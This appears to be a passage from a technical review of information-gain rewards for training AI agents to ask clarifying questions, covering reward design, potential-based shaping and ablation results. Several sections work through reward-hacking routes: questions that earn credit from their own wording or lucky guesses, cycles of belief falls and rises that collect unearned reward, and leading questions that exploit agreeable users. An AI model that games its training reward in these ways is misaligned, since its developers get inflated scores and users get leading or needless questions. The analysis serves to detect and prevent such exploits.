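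InfoPO encourages bundled questions less because it measures information gain only on the agent's next action. Suppose the agent asks for size, colour and payment method in one question. If it then checks whether the size is in stock, the answers about colour and payment method earn little unless the agent repeats them in that action. The agent's messages also get shorter on UserGym and ColBench, which gives no sign of bundling.

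### Leading questions

A yes/no question can be neutral. If the user can only mean 2018 or 2019 and answers truthfully, "Do you mean 2019?" reveals as much as "Which year?" But "You mean 2019, right?" invites agreement, and some users will agree even if they meant 2018. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the tendency to agree regardless of content.

Suppose the two years are equally likely, users who mean 2019 always say "yes", and users who mean 2018 wrongly say "yes" 40% of the time. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The reply has an entropy of 0.88 bits, but 0.49 of those bits come from the unpredictable answers of users who mean 2018. The question's expected information gain is the remaining 0.40 bits, compared with 1 bit for "Which year?" After a "yes", the probability that the user means 2019 is 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71.

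A model that takes every reply at face value becomes certain, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. A reward for lower entropy is therefore 1 bit for the leading question, the same as for the open one. InfoPO's reward, before dividing by length, would also be 1 bit if the model acted on the reply and, without it, would have chosen each year half the time. But after the leading question, the model picks the right year in only 80% of conversations.

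Scoring against the truth can expose the error. A completely certain model would incur an infinite loss after a wrong "yes", so the table assumes that the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to whichever year the reply indicates.

| Average, bits | "Which year?" | Leading question, user never wrongly agrees | Leading question, user wrongly agrees 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the reply | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
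| Entropy reduction | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Likelihood gain | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

The likelihood gain differs between the leading question and the open one only in the last column, where the simulated user sometimes agrees with a false suggestion. If the simulator always corrects false suggestions, both the likelihood gain and the outcome reward score the two questions equally in training, and the difference appears only when real people use the model.

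Limits on the reward weaken the penalty for leading questions even if the simulator sometimes agrees wrongly. In this example, a wrong "yes" lowers the log-probability of the right year by 2.30 nats, but CIGAsk never subtracts more than 0.5. This limit raises the leading question's average reward from 0.05 nats to 0.41, about two thirds of the 0.64 for "Which year?", even though the leading question is nearly worthless.

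The 40% figure is invented, and I know of no measurement of how often the simulators used in this work agree with a false suggestion. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' finding that the small simulator often contradicted the hidden intent. For example, it named research and development when the user meant selling, general and administrative expenses. But the published examples all answer open questions such as "Which expense?", so they show that the simulator makes mistakes, but not whether it tends to agree with false suggestions.

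Stronger simulators probably wrongly agree with leading questions less often than people do. Li and colleagues' prompt repeats the user's real meaning beside every question, so a capable language model is unlikely to contradict that meaning. A person may skim the message or assume the assistant knows better.

Developers know the hidden intent, so they could easily measure how often the simulator agrees with a false suggestion by testing it in a hundred cases. They would need to run the same test with people to learn how often real users wrongly agree, and could then adjust the simulator to roughly match that rate.

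No study has shown that training makes leading questions more common, but trained models do ask questions that contain a guess. Given a trivia question, Li and colleagues' model asked whether the user meant the gangster due to be released from Alcatraz in November 1939, which they consider a sensible clarification. Their other two examples from the same test are open questions, such as "Which year are you asking about?"

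### Credit for the question's own words

A question that contains a guess can also change the score directly. Let x be the conversation before the question, q the question and a the reply. The rise in the log-probability of the true goal g\* has two parts:

log p(g\* | x, q, a) − log p(g\* | x) = [log p(g\* | x, q) − log p(g\* | x)] + [log p(g\* | x, q, a) − log p(g\* | x, q)].

The first bracket is the effect of the question's wording, and the second is the effect of the reply. Deng and colleagues reward the sum. Their derivation sets the first bracket to zero because the user's goal is fixed before the question. But the scorer is a language model, which tends to give a higher probability to words that have just appeared in its context, so the question's wording can still affect the score. Li and colleagues reward only the second bracket, since both of their scores include the question.

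The table compares the two choices for a user who means 2019, assuming that naming a year raises the scorer's probability for that year from 0.5 to 0.8 and that a clear answer raises its probability for the correct year to 0.95.

| Question and reply | Probability of 2019 with the question only | With the reply | Reward if the earlier score omits the question, nats | Reward if it includes the question, nats |
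|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which year?" "2019." | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "You mean 2019, right?" "Just do what I asked." | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0 |
| "You mean 2019, right?" "Yes." | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| "You mean 2018, right?" "No, 2019." | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.56 |

If the earlier score omits the question, a lucky guess earns 0.47 nats from a reply that reveals nothing. Including the question removes that credit, but then a correct guess that the user confirms earns too little, because the wording has already raised the probability of the right answer. A wrong guess that the user corrects earns too much, more than twice as much as the open question, because the wording first made the scorer favour the wrong year.

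These distortions don't cancel out. If the two years are equally likely, a suggestion is right half the time, and its average reward is 0.86 nats when the earlier score includes the question, compared with 0.64 for "Which year?" CIGAsk's reward could therefore favour suggestive questions if the simulator always corrects wrong guesses and suggestions do sway the frozen scorer, but nobody has reported this in training.

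The methods described so far differ in what they compare:

| Method | Does the earlier score include the question or search query? | Can its wording earn credit by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (CIGAsk) | Yes | No |
| Kong and colleagues (InfoPO) | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Neither score includes it | No |
| Deng and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues (Prour) | No | Yes |
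| Auzina and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (IGPO) | No | Yes |
| Andukuri and colleagues | There is no earlier score | Yes |

The risk of rewarding a question for containing the answer seems greatest in Prour's checks of the company's records. The target there is the next function call, and a question such as "Can reservation K7P2 move to the 6 p.m. flight?" already contains most of that call. Prour's average reward rose from near zero to about 0.7 per token over 2,010 training steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise as better evidence from the replies, but they don't report how much of it comes from the questions. Scoring the same targets with the question but no reply would measure the questions' contribution.

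### When a guess pays

If the scorer is perfectly calibrated, a model can't raise its average score through the wording of its questions. It writes each question from the conversation so far and knows nothing more about the user's intent, so it loses at least as much from wrong guesses as it gains from right ones. In practice, this protection can fail.

The scorer may overlook facts in a long conversation. If it does, a question that repeats them would raise the probability of the goal without eliciting new information. Deng and colleagues' sneaker example is evidence against this, though it is only one case. A question asked the customer to confirm grey leather sneakers in size 10, all details that appear in the goal's text, and the customer repeated them. The reward was still slightly negative.

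The other comes from GRPO's rescaling. Suppose 70% of users mean 2019, and the scorer assigns 2019 that probability. The assistant asks "You mean 2019, right?", and the user replies, "Just do what I asked." If the question's wording raises the scorer's probability of 2019 from 0.7 to 0.9, the reward is 0.25 nats when the user means 2019 and −1.10 when they don't. The average is −0.15, so asking should score worse than not asking, which earns 0.

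But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the size of the gap has no effect, as with the four Annas. If half the attempts ask this question and half ask nothing, asking scores higher in seven groups out of ten and lower by the same margin in the other three, so training makes the question more common. Deng and colleagues and Li, Zhang and colleagues both rescale rewards this way.

Under Auzina and colleagues' reward, which has no negative gains, a wrong guess costs nothing even before rescaling.

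A program could reduce the problem by subtracting the higher of the two earlier scores, with the question or without it. In the table above, the four rewards would become 0.64, 0, 0.17 and 0.64. Neither the lucky guess nor the corrected one would then earn more than the open question, though the confirmed guess would still earn too little. This requires one more scorer pass per question, and as far as I know nobody has tried it.

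### Models that answer their own questions

Li and colleagues report two common failures in their models' questions. In one, the model writes a question and then a plausible answer to it, instead of waiting for the user. In the other, it restates the request as a statement, such as "You want to know the operating loss carryforward amount." Neither gives the simulator a real question, so the reply is of little use.

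In the extreme case of an answer-bearing question, the model answers the question itself, as in "Which period are you asking about? As of December 31, 2019." CIGAsk includes this invented answer in both scores, so the answer earns no reward by itself. If the earlier score omitted the model's message, the invented answer would earn a reward whenever it happened to be right.

When a request is ambiguous, CIGAsk adds 0.3 to the reward for any question, good or bad, which could encourage both failures. It also subtracts 0.3 for a malformed question. If that penalty covers these two failures, it cancels the bonus.

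In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, removing the bonus roughly doubled the share of questions that failed in these ways, probably because the model got less practice at asking. Without the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter model asked questions on only 17% of the ambiguous requests and 4% of the clear ones. If the test set has the same share of ambiguous requests as the whole dataset, the model asked about a sixth as many questions as with the bonus, so it produced only about a third as many failed questions in total despite the higher failure rate.

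The bonus doesn't teach the model what to ask. Li and colleagues trained two versions of the 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus, but gave only one the information reward. Both versions asked questions about equally often, but in the one without the information reward, the answer score after a question fell to nearly zero.

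## When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

A model rewarded for gaining information as well as for doing the task may get the most reward by collecting information the task doesn't need. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of added reward, potential-based shaping, that can't have this effect.

Their theory explains some well-known failures. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. According to Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper, there was no penalty for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal.

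Potential-based shaping also charges for the other half. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the added reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the added rewards for an episode with states s₀ to s_T sum to

Σ_t [Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

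When γ = 1, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the added rewards sum to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is zero for a path that returns to its starting state. When γ is smaller, the reward at step t is weighted by γᵗ, and the same cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If every episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which concerns the software that surrounds a language model agent, states the theorem for tasks of fixed length. The expected total of every policy shifts by the same constant, so the best policy remains the best, and the order of all the others is unchanged too. (Its own experiments set all potentials to zero and reward only the quality of the final result.)

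Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of how the environment works, only a difference in potential is sure to leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

### Potentials over beliefs

For a clarifying question, the relevant change of state is a change in belief. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues allowed the reward in a partially observable problem to depend directly on the belief. One of their examples is the highest possible entropy minus the current entropy. With four possible intents, this reward is 0 bits when all four are equally likely and 2 bits when one is certain. They proved that if such a reward is convex, meaning that the reward for a mixture of two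 beliefs is never above the weighted average of their rewards, the highest achievable total reward is convex too. Standard planning methods then need only small changes.

This rewards the level of certainty at every step instead of the change in certainty. An assistant that became certain after one question and kept the conversation going for five more turns would receive 2 bits on each extra turn. Araya-López and colleagues had in mind tasks such as surveillance, which never end and whose aim is knowledge itself. They mention the objection that information is always a means to some other goal, which is mostly right for an assistant that asks questions in order to act.

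Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), used certainty as a potential, so that the added reward is only the change in certainty from one step to the next. They tested this and two other potentials on RockSample, in which a robot on a grid checks rocks of unknown quality. It earns 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for a bad one and earns 10 for leaving. A robot that plans only a few steps ahead tends to leave early, because those 10 points are certain and close. An assistant that answers at once instead of asking a clarifying question makes much the same mistake. With each of the three potentials, the robot earned more of the original reward at the shortest planning horizons, and did not do significantly worse at longer ones. The best potential favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving.

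*Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) argues that a measure of information is a sensible potential because it resembles the ideal one, the best expected future reward. That reward is unknown, but like information measures, it is convex over beliefs and typically highest when the agent is certain. The paper compares the discounted difference in information, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in tasks without a fixed end, with the plain difference, which is easier to interpret as information gained.

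The discounted version rewards a turn that reveals nothing, but discounting later rewards cancels the gain. Suppose the potential is negative entropy, γ is 0.9 and the entropy is 2 bits. A turn that reveals nothing earns −0.9 × 2 + 2 = 0.2. If the next question settles everything, its 2 bits count for only 1.8 because they come a turn later, so the total is 2, the same as for asking that question straight away. This works only if the task's own rewards have the same discount. If they have none, the total is 2.2 and stalling increases the reward. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training agents over many turns, uses separate symbols for the discount on rewards and the discount in its potential term, but the cancellation requires the two to be equal.

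### What likelihood gains add up to

The likelihood gain is a difference in potential. Let b_t be the probability of the true goal after turn t, and let the potential be log b_t. The state here includes the hidden intent, which the training program knows. Without discounting or limits on the gains, the rewards over a conversation add up to

Σ_t (log b_t − log b_{t−1}) = log b_T − log b₀.

If one question misleads the scorer and a later one corrects the error, their added rewards cancel out. This holds even if the policy is its own scorer, as long as the same weights score the whole conversation.

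The request fixes the starting term, log b₀, but the final term depends on what the model asks. With a weight of λ on the information reward, training therefore maximizes the expected task reward plus λ times the expected final log-probability of the true goal. The second part rewards identifying the goal, whether or not that helps with the task.

Suppose that, in the example of the four Annas who all work in Leeds, the user means the second Anna, whose probability is 0.1. The added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if a closing step sets the potential to zero when the assistant answers.

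| Added reward, bits | Answers "Leeds" at once | Asks "Is it the first?", then answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the question | – | 1.74 |
| Total without a closing step | 0 | 1.74 |
| For the closing step | 3.32 | 1.58 |
| Total with a closing step | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Without the closing step, the useless question earns an average of 0.88 bits, or 0.61 nats, over all four Annas. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, as in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task, a weight of 0.1 would be too small to offset the penalty, but a weight of 0.3 would add 0.18 and make asking the question the best policy. With the closing step, asking doesn't change the total added reward, so only the penalty remains.

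None of the training methods described so far includes a closing step. *A²TGPO*, following Wang and colleagues' IGPO, rewards every turn except the last with its information gain, and the last turn with the outcome reward. The earlier gains telescope, but the final belief remains in the total.

### What the closing step would cost

The omission is understandable, because a closing step would defeat most of the information reward's purpose. In ordinary GRPO, where each conversation has one total reward, a closing step would add the same amount to every attempt in a group, and that amount would cancel out. The five failed conversations about the carryforward would again have advantages of zero, and the good question in the third would get no credit.

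Reward-to-go, which credits each turn with its own reward and all later ones, wouldn't restore the credit either. The added rewards from any turn onwards sum to minus the potential before that turn, which the turn can't affect. Suppose the belief in the right figure was 0.5 before the question about the period and 0.95 after the reply. The question would receive 0.69 nats, as would any other opening move. The misread answer that follows would receive 0.05, compared with 0.69 for an answer given while the belief was still 0.5. Training would discourage the misreading more strongly but wouldn't encourage the question.

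By the theorem, if an added reward shifts every policy's expected total reward by the same constant, the policy gradient stays the same on average. The added reward can then help only by reducing noise in the gradient estimate. This is useful with five attempts per request, but the added reward can't favour a good question in a task that the model always fails.

Eck and colleagues' robot benefited from the added reward because its planner looked only a few steps ahead and didn't reach the final step, which subtracts the potential. Methods that reward each question only for its own information gain similarly ignore later steps. As a result, they can credit a good question in a failed conversation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged.

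### Counting the rises and not the falls

Auzina and colleagues' method, ΔBelief-RL, departs further from the theorem by replacing every negative gain with zero. Suppose the probability of the secret word falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.2. The changes in log probability are −0.69 and +0.69 nats, which sum to zero. With the negative change replaced by zero, the cycle earns 0.69 even though the probability ends where it started.

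A game of twenty turns has room for ten such cycles, which together yield 6.9 nats. At the method's weight of 0.1, that is 0.69, more than two thirds of a success reward of 1. The scales in Auzina and colleagues' appendix are less favourable to the exploit. Success adds 2, each turn subtracts 0.05 and each repeated question subtracts 1. Ten cycles without a repeated question would give a total of -0.31, because the twenty turns subtract 1.0, while finding the word on the tenth turn would give 1.5 before any information reward. Cycling raises the total only when the model can't find the word. In that case the model would use all twenty turns anyway and take the same penalties, so the cycles improve its total by 0.69.

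These sums assume that training adds up the rewards of a game, but ΔBelief-RL credits each question only with its own information reward. A question that lowers the belief earns no information reward and gets no credit for the recovery it makes possible, so the information reward does not encourage it. Reward-to-go, which Qian and colleagues value because it credits early moves that enable later ones, would encourage such a question when falls in belief are not penalised.

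The training curves show no sign of cycling. The number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions both fell faster than under ordinary GRPO. A model that had learned to cycle would have kept its games long.

Auzina and colleagues removed the falls because the alternatives trained worse. The raw gains are so large that, even at a weight of 0.1, a single reply could add or subtract more than the whole reward for success. They compared five treatments. The third column shows what each does to the cancellation, using an invented example in which the belief falls by 3 nats in one turn and recovers by 1 nat in each of the next three.

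| Treatment of the gains | Effect on each gain | Total for the fall and recovery | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0 | Noticeably worse |
| Hyperbolic tangent | Squeezed between −1 and 1 | 1.29 | Noticeably worse |
| Lagged reference policy | Measured against older weights | Depends on the lag | Noticeably worse |
| Falls set to zero | Rises unchanged | 3 | Best |
| Falls set to zero, rises rescaled | Between 0 and 1 | Positive | Slightly worse than best |

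They attribute the first and third results to large negative rewards. The hyperbolic tangent compressed the gains so much that useful differences disappeared. The one treatment that telescopes exactly was among the worst, and the best treatment is the one that gives the most reward for the cycle. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gains' sign from the effect of their size. Giving the unmodified gains a smaller weight would test whether the negative gains themselves do harm.

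Penalizing every fall would also punish sensible questions that lower the belief by bad luck. In two published games, the secret word was "honeycrisp". One model asked whether it was a type of red apple, like a Granny Smith or a Fuji, and the simulated user said yes. The other asked whether the fruit was a red apple, such as a Granny Smith, Gala or Red Delicious, and the simulated user said no. The second answer probably made the right word less likely, although the question was about as good as the first.

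A program could avoid both problems by rewarding only new highs. The potential would be the highest log-belief so far, and each turn's reward would be any increase in it. No turn would earn a negative reward, and a fall followed by a recovery would earn nothing, because the belief had reached that level before. The rewards would still telescope to the highest log-belief minus the first. This needs no extra passes through the scorer. But it would still reward a chance high that later replies reverse and, without a closing step, useless knowledge.

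### Rewards with no single potential

Other methods lose the cancellation before they limit anything. The gains in Li and colleagues' CIGAsk measure only the effect of the replies and leave out that of the questions' wording. Over a conversation they add up to

log b_T − log b₀ − Σ_t w_t,

where w_t is the change in log-probability caused by the wording of question t alone.

Suppose it is already clear that the user means 2019, and the model gives the right figure a probability of 0.95. The model asks, "So you want 2018?" If the wording lowers the probability to 0.6 and the reply "No, 2019" restores it to 0.95, the reward is 0.46 nats, or 0.14 after CIGAsk's weight of 0.3, despite no net change in the probability. The model could repeat this, though the limit of three questions per attempt keeps the total gain small. Counting the wording's effect on the probability would make the sum telescope,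 but it would again reward a lucky guess. A closing step would cancel that reward over the whole conversation.

CIGAsk's bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous isn't a difference in potential. *HarnessMDP* includes a proposition that rewards for patterns of action can change the best policy. If the model learned to infer the right year from the table, it would still earn 0.3 for asking and lose 0.3 for answering directly, so asking a needless question could remain the better choice.

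Kong and colleagues' InfoPO scores a different action at each turn, so its rewards are not changes in a single function of the state and do not cancel over the conversation. Hu and colleagues' method leaves out earlier searches when it scores a new one, so finding the same document twice earns the same gain twice. But it averages the search rewards, so repetition brings no advantage.

Rescaling within a group can also break the cancellation. Li et al. and Kong et al. both subtract the mean information reward of all scored turns in a group from each turn's reward, then divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a single question reveals the year in one conversation and earns 0.64 nats, while another conversation needs two questions that earn 0.32 nats each. Both conversations total 0.64 nats before rescaling. Afterwards, the single question has an advantage of 1.41 and the other two have −0.71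 each, so the conversations total 1.41 and −1.41.

A preference for the shorter conversation may be welcome, but it comes from the rescaling, not the task. If the average gain in a group were negative, subtracting it would favour extra questions instead. Dividing by the standard deviation is less of a problem for a potential with a closing step, because a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential. Without a closing step, the division makes the weight of the final belief vary between requests.

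### Whether the guarantee matters in practice

No current method keeps the guarantee, as the table shows for six of them.

| Method | Do a fall and an equal recovery cancel before rescaling? | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | Training has no task reward to preserve |
| Wang and colleagues (IGPO) | Yes | The final belief stays in the total |
| Auzina and colleagues | No | Falls count as zero |
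| Li and colleagues | No | The wording of questions is left out, and gains have limits |
| Hu and colleagues | No | Every search has the same starting point |
| Kong and colleagues | No | Every turn scores a different action |

The guarantee can be restored for any of these rewards that accompany a task reward. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converted exploration bonuses into a potential-based form that leaves the set of best policies unchanged. In two small grid worlds, this kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up learning. For clarifying questions without discounting, the simplest conversion would subtract the sum of the information rewards from the reward for the final action. In whole-conversation GRPO, though, the information rewards would again have no effect.

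Grid worlds are small enough for an agent to find the best policy and fully exploit a faulty bonus. Training for clarifying questions usually stops long before that point. CIGAsk, for example, runs for at most 300 steps, and its reward for correct answers encourages the model to use what it learns. The effect of the early updates therefore matters more than which policy would be best after unlimited training. Rewarding replies that look useful probably improves the model in most tasks, because a model that knows more about the goal usually does better. The results reported so far are consistent with this, but none of these studies compared its reward with a version guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

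The risk grows with longer training and on tasks the model can't yet solve, where it can earn only the information reward. An outcome reward offers little protection on those tasks because every attempt receives the same amount. Developers who remove negative gains can check whether the model is being rewarded for repeated falls and rises in belief by comparing the sum of the rewarded rises with the net change in log-belief. The two are equal in a conversation that improves steadily. If belief falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and returns to 0.2 ten times, the rewarded rises total 6.9 nats, while the net change is zero.

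## Weighing the information reward against task success

No current method guarantees that its information reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the weight given to that reward relative to the outcome reward matters a lot. Developers can add the two rewards with a fixed weight, normalise each separately before adding them, change the weight from group to group, or drop the outcome reward altogether.

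An invented group of five attempts at the carryforward request shows how the first three differ. The model asks one question in each attempt. In two attempts it asks "Which period are you asking about?", which gains 0.64 nats, and in the other three it asks for more context, which gains 0.02. In the first version of the group, all five attempts end in a wrong answer. In the second, one of the attempts with the period question succeeds, and in the other the model misreads the table. The figures are the advantages each question gets in a failed attempt.

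| How the rewards combine | All fail: period | All fail: more context | One succeeds: period | One succeeds: more context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 1.22 | −0.82 | −0.39 | −0.54 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 1.22 | −0.82 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| Separate normalisation | 1.22 | −0.82 | 0.72 | −1.32 |
| InfoPO's adaptive weight | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.63 |

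When all five attempts in a group fail, the outcome reward doesn't distinguish between them, so the information reward alone determines their advantages. GRPO's rescaling cancels the size of a fixed weight in these groups, so a small weight has the same effect as a large one.

### A fixed weight

In ΔBelief-RL, the method that Auzina and colleagues used for Twenty Questions, the reward for each turn is

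r_t = r_end + λ max(ΔBelief_t, 0) + r_penalty,

where r_end is the reward for the result of the game, ΔBelief_t is the rise in the log-probability of the secret word, and r_penalty covers long games, repeated questions and bad formatting. They tried several values of λ. Training was stable at 0.05, worked best at 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or above.

They attribute this to a mismatch of scales. The result of a game has a fixed range, but the belief reward has no upper limit, because a probability can start arbitrarily close to zero. Finding the word adds 2 to the reward. With λ at 0.1, a reply must raise the word's log-probability by 20 nats to add as much, and only the most extreme gains are that large. With λ at 0.5, it takes 4 nats, which is the gain from raising the word's probability from 1% to 55%, so one or two good replies can add as much as winning. A higher λ also makes penalties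 easier to offset. Repeating a question subtracts 1, which takes a gain of 10 nats to offset with λ at 0.1 but only 2 nats with λ at 0.5.

The information reward's weight cancels in groups where only that reward varies, so the collapse probably began in groups with mixed results or different penalties. In those groups, a high weight makes the information reward stronger than the signals that train the model to finish the game.

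A good value of λ for one method is a poor guide to the right value for another. Measuring the gain in bits instead of nats multiplies it by 1.44, which has the same effect as raising λ from 0.1 to 0.144. Dividing the gain by the length of the target text changes the scale by much more. Hu and colleagues' best weight of 0.6 for search is consistent with the collapse at 0.5, since they averaged the rewards over the searches and scored groups of short answers. Developers who use a fixed weight have to retune it whenever they change the measure, the scorer or the kind of task.

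### Normalising the two rewards separately

CIGAsk avoids the search by putting both rewards on a common scale before adding them. Li and colleagues calculate the advantage of a token in a clarifying question as

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R) + β (r − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here R is the conversation's reward for the final answer plus the bonus for deciding correctly whether to ask, and r is the question's information reward. The first mean and standard deviation are taken over the conversations in the group, and the second over the group's questions with a non-zero information reward. Other tokens get only the first term. If no question earned an information reward, the formula reduces to ordinary GRPO. Because β is 1, an r one standard deviation above its mean adds as much credit as an R one standard deviation above its mean.

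This is the only scheme in the table that encourages the question about the period in a failed attempt when other attempts succeeded. The misread answer that followed the question still gets −0.50.

Li and colleagues also multiply each gain by 0.3 before this step, but the normalisation cancels that factor, leaving β as the effective weight. The 0.3 can matter only relative to the fixed penalty for malformed questions, and only if the same average includes that penalty.

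Because the information reward is normalised separately, the information advantages of the questions in a group add up to zero. This part of the reward therefore favours some questions over others but doesn't favour asking over answering. If only one of the five attempts asks a question, and asks only one, the question's reward equals the mean and its information advantage is zero, however good it was. That must have been common at the start of CIGAsk's training, because the imitation-trained model never asked anything in tests. The bonus was there to get the model to start asking, since the information reward couldn't.

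The ablation results fit this account. The table includes the runs where Li and colleagues removed one or both rewards from the 7-billion-parameter model and those where they changed the size of the bonus.

| Information reward | Bonus | Answer score | Score when it asked | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.3 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| No | 0.3 | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
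| Yes | None | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| No | None | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| Yes | 0.1 | 0.702 | – | 68% | 18% |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.703 | – | 79% | 19% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bonus governs when the model asks and the information reward what it asks.

The first half of that conclusion is secure. Every run with a bonus asked about at least 68% of the ambiguous requests, while runs without one asked about at most 17%. The second half rests on smaller differences between single runs. The scores after asking aren't strictly comparable, because each version chose different requests to ask about. The models trained with a bonus of 0.1 or 0.5 also got lower answer scores than the model trained with no bonus, which is hard to explain except by chance or great sensitivity to the setting. In either case, a difference of 0.05 between two runs is weak evidence. Two results support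 the information reward. Removing it lowered scores by about the same amount with the bonus (0.051) as without it (0.053), and the smaller model's answers after asking were far worse when the reward was missing.

Li and colleagues suggest that the spread of meanings among sampled answers could replace the ambiguity labels that the bonus needs, but they haven't tested it.

### A weight that depends on the group

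InfoPO also normalises the two rewards separately, and Kong and colleagues then multiply the information part by a gate:

A = A_outcome + β g A_info, with g = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the final rewards within the group, and T is a constant called the temperature. When every attempt gets the same final reward, s is 0 and g is 0.5, its highest value. As the final rewards spread out, g falls. When the rewards are summed with a fixed weight, the information reward automatically dominates if the final rewards are equal and matters less if they differ. The gate restores this effect, which normalising the rewards separately removes.

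How much it shrinks depends on the settings. The table gives the product β g for groups of five attempts, each of which either succeeds (1) or fails (0).

| Successes out of five | UserGym settings | ColBench settings | τ²-Bench settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00003 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00001 |

On τ²-Bench, the gate gives the information reward a small weight in groups with equal results and practically none in other groups. On the other two benchmarks, the weight varies but never falls below about half of its maximum, at least for results between 0 and 1. InfoPO gives the information reward at most a quarter of the weight that CIGAsk does. This is why, in the first table, the good question in a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage when another attempt succeeds.

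Kong and colleagues report that InfoPO trains stably with β anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, whereas ΔBelief-RL collapsed at 0.5. The results differ because InfoPO applies β to a normalised reward that the gate has at least halved, while ΔBelief-RL applies it to the raw reward in nats.

The ablations remove one part at a time. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Version | 7B model | 4B model |
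|---|---|---|
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| Without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Without normalising the information reward | 0.400 | 0.443 |
| Without the outcome reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Best baseline without an information reward | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Untrained | 0.267 | 0.326 |

Removing either the gate or normalisation makes the larger model do slightly worse than the best method with no information reward. Without the gate, the smaller model does only slightly better than that method. So InfoPO's advantage also depends on how the information measure enters the update, and the measure alone would have given little or no advantage.

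Removing the gate lengthened conversations, made generic questions more common, and made training less stable. More runs collapsed, which Kong and colleagues define as ending with a score below half that of the run's best checkpoint. With the gate, the information reward grew during training on UserGym, but its share of the update shrank. The outcome reward accounted for more of the update as the model's results began to vary.

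The ablation doesn't show that the weight has to adapt. If the version without the gate used β as its fixed weight, the information reward counted at least twice as much in every group as it did with the gate, so some or all of the damage could come from too high a weight. A run on UserGym with a constant weight of about 0.15 would separate the effect of a high weight from the effect of a fixed one.

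### No outcome reward

The drop to 0.312 and 0.319 makes training on information alone look hopeless, but the results vary by task. In ColBench, the share of programs by the 4-billion-parameter model that passed every test rose from 15.3% before training to 28.5% with the information reward alone. On τ²-Bench, its success rate fell from 13.1% to 10.1%. A likely reason is that writing code to match a user's reply is most of the work in ColBench, so making the next action depend on the reply comes close to doing the task. A customer-service agent can keep looking things up in response to what the customer says and never change the booking. (The larger model's figures for this ablation contain an error. They put the average share of tests passed below the share of programs that passed them all, which is impossible.)

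Deng and colleagues also trained their clarifier without an outcome reward, which suits a model that only asks questions. The agent usually fails even when it knows everything the customer wants, so the outcome would be a very noisy measure of how good the questions were.

Their reward doesn't penalize questions for taking up the customer's time. Staying silent earns zero, so a question is worth asking whenever its expected gain is above zero, however small. They varied the maximum number of clarifications per task to see how the number of questions affects success. They call this forced sampling, which presumably means that the clarifier had to ask.

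The average success rate rose from about 15% with no clarification to over 21% at an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. The total number of steps, which includes the questions, went up and down:

| Maximum clarifications | Total steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.2 | About 15% |
| 2 | 22.1 | No better |
| 6 | 26.5 | Rising |
| 16 | 23.6 | Still rising |
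| Above 16 | Up to 25.1 | Flat or falling |

Deng and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak to too many exchanges, which they say clutter the conversation and distract the agent. They may be right, but with 165 tasks the decline could be noise. The rise of about six points before the peak is less likely to be chance, although taking the best of several limits exaggerates it.

When the trained clarifier decided how often to ask, it asked 1.3 times per task and the agent succeeded on 17.8% of tasks. If the peak is real, the information reward produced a clarifier that asks too little for this agent. The reward depends on how much information the scorer gains about the goal, but the agent may need a fact repeated, or provided later, to act on it. Deng and colleagues recommend that a separate controller decide whether a question's expected benefit justifies the burden on the user.

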